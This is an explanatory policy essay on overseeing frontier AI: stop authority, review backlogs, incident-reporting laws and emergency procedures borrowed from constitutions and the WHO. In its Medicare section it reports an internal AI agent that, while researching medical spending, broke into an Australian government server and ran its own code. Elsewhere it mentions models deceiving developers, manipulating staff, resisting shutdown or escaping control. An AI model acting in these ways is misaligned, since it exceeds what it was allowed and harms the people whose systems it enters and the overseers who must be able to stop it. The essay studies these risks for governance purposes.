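In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but object that such evaluators have no power to stop anything, only to look, warn and perhaps publish.

Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages the evaluators lack. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and the bank knows in advance what comes next. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

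They therefore propose a supervisor with stop authority, in the form of an independent team inside each company. All the participating companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the team from it. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt only what was on a short published list, such as:

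- starting a training run above a set amount of computation
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

The person holding the stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

An outside evaluator's lack of authority to stop a system matters most when executives understand a danger and want to go ahead anyway. The evaluator can then do little except threaten to publicise it. At OpenAI, however, the engineers had not understood the danger, and an experienced outsider reading the same logs in May might have recognised it, even without the power to stop the tests. Access and the authority to stop a system therefore address different failures, and companies have been willing to offer only access.

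### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to publish two time periods for every new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. With these figures, the company would publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before taking the next important step.

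Suppose a company releases a new model every 90 days and one team needs 120 days to review each. The team finishes the first review 120 days after that model's release and falls another 30 days behind with each one, so it finishes the fifth 240 days after release, when the company has already released two more models. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". A second team would clear it, even though each review would still take longer than the interval between releases. The ratio of review time to release interval is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against using it as one. A company could also improve the ratio by starting the review clock late or by defining a review so narrowly that it finished quickly.

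A company could publish its two clocks, its rule and the names of those who hold each power as soon as next week, without anyone's agreement. The paper asks only for this step now. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a system, and a law would make the arrangement last. The first step would show the public who can stop a system, but it wouldn't give that power to anyone new. It could still be worth taking, because a company that had to name someone might discover that nobody there has the power.

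### The weaknesses its authors admit

Rosenbacke and colleagues list many problems left for later. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. The first company to accept a binding stop would also slow itself while its competitors continued. They suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. Somebody would still have to write rules on how much evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal.

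Fear of blame could still distort decisions, and a complicated failure may not be any one person's fault. Published records could reveal weaknesses to attackers, and a list of who holds each power could show outsiders whom to pressure. Large companies could bear the costs of oversight more easily than small ones. Hospitals, banks and ministries would each need their own definition of an important decision.

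The supervisor would depend on the company for information, and many of the people qualified for the job would have worked for an AI company or hope to. Somebody would also have to watch the supervisor. The proposal assumes that engineers can shut a system down, but that assumption fails if the system resists or acts faster than people can respond. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, to support their ideas, but they call them "principles, not proof". People designed those mechanisms for slower systems, mostly within one country, and for mistakes they could usually undo.

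### Should any worker be able to stop a system?

Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord if something looks wrong, and nobody may punish a worker for pulling it. In many of Toyota's plants, a pull first brings a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption. The defect is also usually something both people can see, such as a badly fitted door, whereas two AI researchers may disagree about whether a test result means anything.

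Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. This applies the one-objection rule to a short list of people, and it works only if each of them has heard what their own engineers think. On the evening before the January 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which all seven people on board died, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected.

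Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous and complex operations with few accidents, find that these organisations pay attention to near misses, protect people who disagree and can interrupt routine work when a danger appears. These findings fit the idea of letting every worker stop work, but they are weak evidence that doing so prevents accidents, because the researchers chose organisations with good records, and those organisations also had well-trained staff and years of practice. The number of stops is also hard to interpret, since many stops may mean that workers are alert or that the company keeps making mistakes it should have caught earlier.

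Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies the idea to AI. The report draws on expert interviews and assumes that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced systems. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a single point of contact. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it could manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision.

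The time limit matters because a large staff will make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people can stop a training run and each does so wrongly once every five years, causing 200 needless halts a year. The run would lose 200 hours, or about 2% of the year, if each halt lasted an hour, but 200 days if each lasted a day and none overlapped. If only 20 people could stop the run, there would be four needless halts a year, but those 20 might never see a warning sign that an engineer noticed. The case for letting everyone order a short halt is therefore fairly good for training runs, which a company can resume. It is weaker for a model already in use, because hospitals or utilities may depend on it and even an hour without it could do harm.

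A hostile employee could also use the stop to sabotage the work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not trigger one themselves, with the compliance or risk team required to review each request quickly. This would prevent most sabotage but would be too slow if a system could escape control within minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse considers that possibility speculative but does not rule it out, and recommends the immediate stop for anyone who wants to minimize risk.

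Workers must also believe that they can use the stop safely. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld protection for employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but this gives nobody a right to halt the whole project. Some American agencies have had cases of retaliation against dissenters even though they forbid it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse's version of this process for an AI project would let a representative argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. Anonymity is harder to keep if only a few people have seen the test result behind the objection.

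The speed of a warning channel is easier to test than people's trust in it. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. An AI company could run a similar test by planting a suspicious log entry on a Saturday night and measuring how long it takes for a warning to reach someone with the authority to stop the system.

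## How soon must a company warn a government, and what happens to the report?

An AI company that recognises a danger may also have to tell a government about it. An incident report is a notice to an authority, due within a set time, that a specified kind of problem has occurred. Governments need these reports because they can't see a developer's logs, and because one company's accident may reveal a weakness that others share. But the time limit usually starts only when someone at the company notices the incident.

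### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines according to the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

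California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York amended its own law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But New York's deadline is 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

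The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, also sets a 72-hour deadline, down from 15 days in an earlier discussion draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee after its introduction in July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act |
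|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Bill |
| Trigger | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control, if harm such as injury or death follows; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's | Catastrophic harm; any unauthorised access to weights; any loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
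| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Contents | Events, harm, the model's role, the company's response and the cause | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use | Similar to California's | Date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |
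| What officials must do | No duty to restrict the model | Review the report | No duty to restrict the model | Review the report |

The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadline for filing it. In California, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft until it causes harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that the developer can see the theft but usually not what the thieves do next. They prefer the approach of the International Health Regulations, which require a government to notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to stolen weights and loss of control.

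However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and companies could disagree for years about what the term covers. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a cybersecurity precedent. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

Nobody who receives a report under these laws has to do much with it. California's Office of Emergency Services "may" pass one to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The office's first annual summary for the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report could lead the Secretary of Commerce to issue an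 emergency order, but the under secretary would not have to request one.

A second U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, does give officials a deadline. Companies would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. That would make it harder for officials to ignore a report, though Congress is poorly suited to deciding on a response within days. The duty would also start late, because the bill leaves the Secretary of Commerce to decide by regulation which models and developers it covers.

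### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare site's server, where it read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

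| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after searching billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed |

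News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government.

A reporting law could have shortened the middle period. The table below assumes that each law covered the breach and that its reporting deadline ran from 12 August. OpenAI's staff may have found the breach earlier, in which case some of the deadlines would have been earlier too.

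| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Would this breach have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company learns that its model was involved | 17 August | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | The company discovers the incident | 27 August | Probably not |
| New York | The company determines that an incident occurred | 15 August | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | The company has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 15 August | Perhaps, as a loss of control |

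California's definition would probably have excluded the breach because nobody died or was injured, and OpenAI has not said that the agent deceived it. The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply. An agent that breaks into a government server while doing routine research has arguably escaped its developer's control, but OpenAI could reply that the agent was still working on its assigned task and that staff could have shut it down. The EU case is also doubtful, because the direct damage was small and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident nearly always requires harm.

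When the clock starts can matter as much as how many hours the company has. Suppose a company has 72 hours to report, an engineer finds convincing evidence on 1 August, and a committee confirms it on 12 August. The report is due on 4 August if the clock starts when the company has a reasonable belief, but on 15 August if it starts when the company makes a determination. Under the second rule, the company could gain time by delaying the committee's confirmation.

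None of these rules would have shortened the longest delay, because a company that hasn't read its logs hasn't discovered anything to report. A law could instead require developers to search the logs of their most capable agents within a fixed time. With 14 days to search and 72 hours to report, Australia would have learned of the breach by 6 July, if the search had found it. Searching would be expensive, but without a duty to search, a reporting deadline gives companies a reason not to look.

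The reports would also have gone to Brussels, Sacramento, New York or Washington, and none of these laws clearly requires officials to tell Australia. OpenAI did tell the affected agency, but it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that employees had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon accepted it would have been better to go directly to government officials and said OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

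The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's own procedures worked well for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed to recognise a novel incident like this one, so officials were slow to consider what the incident meant beyond one insecure website.

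On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify the government "rapidly" of a cybersecurity incident. Ministers plan to introduce legislation in 2027. They will need to set a deadline in hours and name an office that is staffed at night. Otherwise, a company could comply by sending another email to the same inbox.

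### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Laws that wait for harm leave governments little time to prevent it. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system for the most extreme risks, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model poses no such threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this argument.
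2. **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in real software. If such a user did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if no attack followed. The definition would adapt to each new model without a new law. It would also cover near misses, which Ortega argues other dangerous industries already treat as reportable.

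The definition relies on the developer to write claims that evidence could contradict. A company that claimed only to have taken "reasonable precautions" would seldom have an incident under this definition, so the agency would need the power to reject a vague case. Ortega's proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the Medicare breach, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

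A government that receives a warning within 24 hours still has to know which events call for an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for an emergency response when humans lose control of an AI system. Companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate, and experts disagreed about which warning signs mattered most. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers hold regular exercises. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

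Governments should define an emergency before they run an exercise, because an exercise is of little use if the participants disagree about whether an emergency has begun. They could start with a few observable events, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission, and add others as experts learn more.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) sketches what each party would do after an alarm. The developer would spend the first six hours preserving logs and pausing access to the model where possible. An independent evaluator would then check the developer's explanation. Between 24 and 48 hours, officials would decide whether to halt access or warn other developers and foreign governments, and by the third day they would explain the situation to the public. The plan is an early proposal published to invite criticism, but it suggests that 72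 hours is too long for the worst incidents, because a company that used all the time allowed by the FRONTIER Act could send its first notice after officials should already have acted.

### Slow and widespread harm

Some serious harms have no moment from which to count a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for a sudden event, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well when many small harms added up.

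California's law defines catastrophic risk by what happens in "a single incident", so it has no way to add up harms spread across many cases. For example, people used the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania, though it is often impossible to tell whether a particular conversation caused someone's illness.

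The researchers suggest that officials assess incidents with the same cause as a group, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. This would suit the agent intrusions of 2026, most of which did little damage individually. For harms that never stop, the researchers propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks use for fraud: a bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed a preset limit.

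For AI, this would take three steps. Developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. Developers would then monitor these harms continuously. Finally, regulators would set the limits that trigger a report. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, 0.07% of whom show signs of a mental health crisis, and the limit is 0.08%. If a new version raised the share to 0.09%, the developer would have to report it. That would be 100,000 more people a week, even though no single conversation would have required a report.

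Tolerance limits can make existing harm seem acceptable. In this example, 350,000 people a week would be in trouble before the new version appeared, and nobody would have to report anything while the number stayed level. Regulators should therefore also ask whether the starting level is too high. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that reliable baselines will need much more data, most of which the developers hold. Their ten cases also involved judgments that other assessors might have made differently.

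### Too many reports or too few

Companies may report too little because the report itself can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter rules. Weak enforcement also lowers the penalty they can expect for not reporting. In 2020, the US Chemical Safety Board adopted a rule requiring companies to report certain accidental chemical releases. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces ‘first-ever enforcement action’ on reporting rule* describes the first penalty under it. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility with billions of dollars in yearly revenue, agreed to pay $45,273 for failing to report an injury in 2023.

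The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that thought it had a 5% chance of being caught after 30 days would face an expected fine of at most $1.5 million, which might be less than the cost of a scandal. Employees who reported an incident themselves would make the company more likely to be caught. The bill would let the public submit reports, but it does not protect employees who do so from being fired.

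Heavy fines and vague definitions can cause the opposite problem, in which companies report every oddity to protect themselves and officials overlook the important cases. A short first notice with details to follow, as in the EU code, helps because companies can report quickly without finishing an investigation, and officials can ask for more only when a case seems serious.

Aviation has dealt with both problems by separating near misses from accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could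 suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the programme instead, removing names before it shares the reports.

Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA around 100,000 reports a year. The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sent a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify investigators of an accident immediately.

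An AI version could offer lower fines to developers that promptly reported near misses. Confidentiality would be harder to provide because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. It would also be harder to decide what counts as unintentional. OpenAI did not intend its agent to enter the Medicare portal, but it chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards. A sensible rule might reduce the fine for the breach itself while leaving the company liable for any delay in telling the victim.

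### Who investigates?

A report gives officials the company's account of what happened, and someone else may need to check it. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary no power to subpoena documents about an incident, and it appropriates no money for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill's only basis for the office is one line in the definitions. The under secretary would then have to carry out ambitious duties with few staff and no right to ask follow-up questions.

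The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has much stronger powers. Congress created it in 1967 and made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA. Its investigators can inspect wreckage, demand records and question witnesses under subpoena. The board cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. People who sue for damages may not use the board's reports as evidence, which makes witnesses somewhat more willing to cooperate.

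The United States tried a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 under an executive order. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It still concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and Microsoft afterwards tied part of its executives' pay to security. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Officials could end the inquiry without asking Congress because no statute had established the board.

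A statute gives investigators only partial protection. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, but the board continued its work, and abolishing it would take an act of Congress. An AI investigation board would need the same statutory protection, especially if it might have to criticise the government that appointed it. The need for independence is also an argument against giving one agency all the tasks in Ortega's proposal, because an agency that had ordered a developer to adopt safeguards might be reluctant to find that those safeguards had caused a later accident.

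The NTSB usually takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, long enough for a developer to release several newer models. It partly makes up for the delay by publishing preliminary facts within about a month and issuing recommendations early when a danger needs action before the investigation ends. An AI board could do the same if the developer had preserved the logs and the version of the model involved.

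## What do emergency procedures in constitutions, public health and finance show?

Constitutions, health treaties and banking laws contain emergency procedures because people who have to prevent harm cannot wait for the facts. The designers of these procedures have to decide who declares the emergency, who then uses the extra powers, how long those powers last and who reviews their use.

### Rome's dictators

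The Roman Republic divided its highest office between two consuls, each of whom could veto the other. This guarded against a new king but could prevent a decision while an enemy approached. In grave danger, the Romans appointed a dictator, whose orders no other official could veto. They did so 12 times during Hannibal's invasion of Italy alone.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) treats the Roman dictatorship as a model for later emergency powers. In its account, the senate decided that an emergency existed, the consuls named the dictator, and the dictator served for at most six months to restore the constitution, not to change it. The senators did not receive the emergency power themselves, so they had less reason to invent an emergency.

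The rules may not have been so firm. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist van den Berge cites research showing that six of the 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed in office well beyond six months, and that no surviving source describes this as controversial. Seven passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. Van den Berge concludes that religion and public morality, especially the duty of good faith, probably restrained dictators more than any formal limit did. The evidence is thin because much of it comes from Livy, who wrote centuries later and mixed history with legend. But formal limits certainly did not stop ambitious generals with loyal armies. In 82 BC Sulla had himself appointed dictator and used the office against his personal enemies, and Julius Caesar later took the office for life.

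### A majority that rises with each renewal

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wanted a limit on emergency powers that did not depend on a leader's good character. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two. After that, the emergency would end unless the legislature renewed it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last.

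| Stage | Votes needed | Further time allowed | Longest total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| First renewal | More than 50% | 2 months | 2½ months |
| Second renewal | 60% | 2 months | 4½ months |
| Third renewal | 70% | 2 months | 6½ months |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 2 months each | No fixed limit |

A president whose party held 55% of the seats could keep an emergency going for about two and a half months without help from the opposition. With 75%, the president could keep it going for about six and a half months. Only a danger that nearly everyone recognised could justify special powers for longer. South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. A state of emergency there lasts 21 days, and the National Assembly can extend it by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs an ordinary majority, and later ones need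 60%.

Ackerman's rule gives a small minority great power in a long crisis. At the last stage, 88 members of a 435-member chamber could end the emergency, or demand concessions for letting it continue. The legislature could still pass an ordinary law by a simple majority. The rule is partly meant to encourage this, because the legislature would then have to decide which powers to make permanent. But if it was too divided to pass a law, a temporary ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights would lapse even though the model was still as dangerous.

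The rule also works only in a large body. On a board of five, a simple majority and 60% both mean three votes, and 70% and 80% both mean four, so the four stages of renewal become two. A small AI safety board that wanted the same protection would have to send its later renewals to a legislature or another larger body.

Some lawyers doubt that any written procedure can work. Oren Gross, whose argument van den Berge discusses, thinks a government facing a calamity will sometimes have to break the law, and that this does less damage than constantly bending the constitution to fit. Van den Berge answers that the Roman example shows officials can have very wide powers and still be bound by principles of justice. Van den Berge also criticises Ackerman for believing that rigid formal limits controlled Rome's dictators. That criticism is fair, but Ackerman's rule depends on a leader giving up the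 powers after losing the vote, not on his reading of Roman history.

### Emergencies that do not end

The main objection to emergency powers is that they become permanent. In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank failures of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. But the president can renew it by publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress.

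This sunset clause has done little to end emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. President Carter made the first in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and President Trump renewed it in November 2025.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. It lost that power in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, a threshold that Diamond (2026) calls effectively insurmountable in *One Emergency After Another*.

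In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted to end it, and he vetoed their resolution. The House vote to override the veto, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. The emergency continued until President Biden ended it in January 2021. Under Ackerman's rule, the 181 members who supported the president, 42% of those voting, would have been too few for even the first renewal.

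The total of 91 overstates the problem in one way, because most of the declarations imposed economic sanctions on foreign governments or individuals. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that presidents have long used the sanctions law as a routine tool of foreign policy, and that Congress has largely accepted this. Before 2019, presidents had declared only five national emergencies for other purposes, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina.

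More recent use better supports the objection. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared seven in the first month of his second term, and the Brennan Center's list shows 11 by June 2026. Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center and campaigns for tighter limits, argues that most of these declarations bypassed Congress and that none answered a true emergency. A declaration gives the president access to special powers in 137 provisions of federal law. Diamond finds that nearly 100 of these provisions require only the declaration.

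Courts have been more willing to limit how presidents use emergency powers than to question whether an emergency exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency law, more than ten months after he announced the broadest of them. The ruling left the underlying emergency declaration in place, and Trump renewed it in March. Review after the fact can therefore remove a measure, but only after companies have paid or planned around it. *The Pandemic Constitution*, by Abiri and Guidi, describes courts' reactions to COVID-19 restrictions around the world as incoherent and ineffective, and attributes this to a lack of recent precedents.

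The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed in 2022 that an emergency declaration should expire within about 20 days unless Congress approved it, and that Congress should vote each year on whether to renew it. A president would then need support to continue an emergency, and opponents would no longer need a two-thirds majority to end it. Israel's experience suggests that yearly votes may not be enough. Its parliament, the Knesset, has kept the country in a state of emergency since 1948, and Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal became routine. A majority that has approved an emergency many times has little reason to stop. Ackerman's rising threshold addresses this problem, but no country has tested his full version.

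Katz and McCubbins (2018), in *Constitutions of Exception*, argue that clauses for suspending a constitution threaten democratic stability. The powers they discuss can interrupt elections or put soldiers in government. A power to keep one AI model offline for two weeks is far narrower, but if it were vaguely written, officials could still use it to punish a company they disliked.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

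The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, set out the procedure:

1. A government that learns of a worrying event has 48 hours to assess it. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
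2. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists. The government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours.
3. The Director-General, who heads the WHO, consults that government and calls a meeting of an emergency committee of outside experts.
4. The committee hears the government's views. It then advises on whether there is an emergency and what countries should do.
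5. The Director-General decides, taking account of the advice, the scientific evidence and the risk of spread.
6. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers. They expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

Neither the committee nor the affected government can veto a declaration. But the Director-General has little power after declaring an emergency, because countries may ignore the recommendations. A declaration mainly attracts attention and money, and gives health ministries a reason to act.

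| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO learns of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 | 7 May 2022 |
| Committee first meets | 6 August 2014 | 22 January 2020 | 23 June 2022 |
| Director-General declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 | 23 July 2022 |
| Days before the first meeting | 136 | 22 | 47 |
| Days from the first meeting to the declaration | 2 | 8 | 30 |

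In the Ebola outbreak, nearly all the delay came before the committee met. Its members agreed unanimously within two days, but by then the disease had killed more than 900 people. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June 2014 and worried that the affected countries would see it as hostile. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting in 2009, when it declared an emergency over a strain of influenza that turned out milder than many had feared. The Ebola outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and an independent panel called the delay unjustifiable.

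The COVID-19 committee split when it first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency a week later, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. An independent panel reported in 2021 that he could have done so at the first meeting. It criticized governments more harshly, because many waited to see what would happen and wasted most of February. Some took serious measures only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal effect under the regulations at the time. Those governments lost about six weeks by not acting on the declaration, compared with the one week that an earlier declaration would have gained.

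The mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Two days later Tedros declared one, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. By then there were more than 16,000 reported cases in 75 countries and territories, though only five deaths. A committee veto would have blocked the July declaration. New cases began to fall in August, but vaccination and changes in behaviour probably explain much of the decline, so it is hard to say how much the declaration helped. The members who opposed it also had reasons to do so, since the disease was seldom fatal and was spreading mostly among men who have sex with men.

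Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not objected in time. The United States objected in time and is not bound by them. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General can declare when a contagious disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies and economies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and a new committee of member countries will help put the regulations into practice.

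The new level gives legal meaning to the kind of alarm that governments responded to in March 2020. It would have done little about Ebola, where officials hesitated to raise any alarm. Several reviewers had suggested a lower level of warning for that situation, which a Director-General could have used in June 2014 with less fear of offending anyone. The countries did not adopt it, and they left the Director-General's recommendations non-binding.

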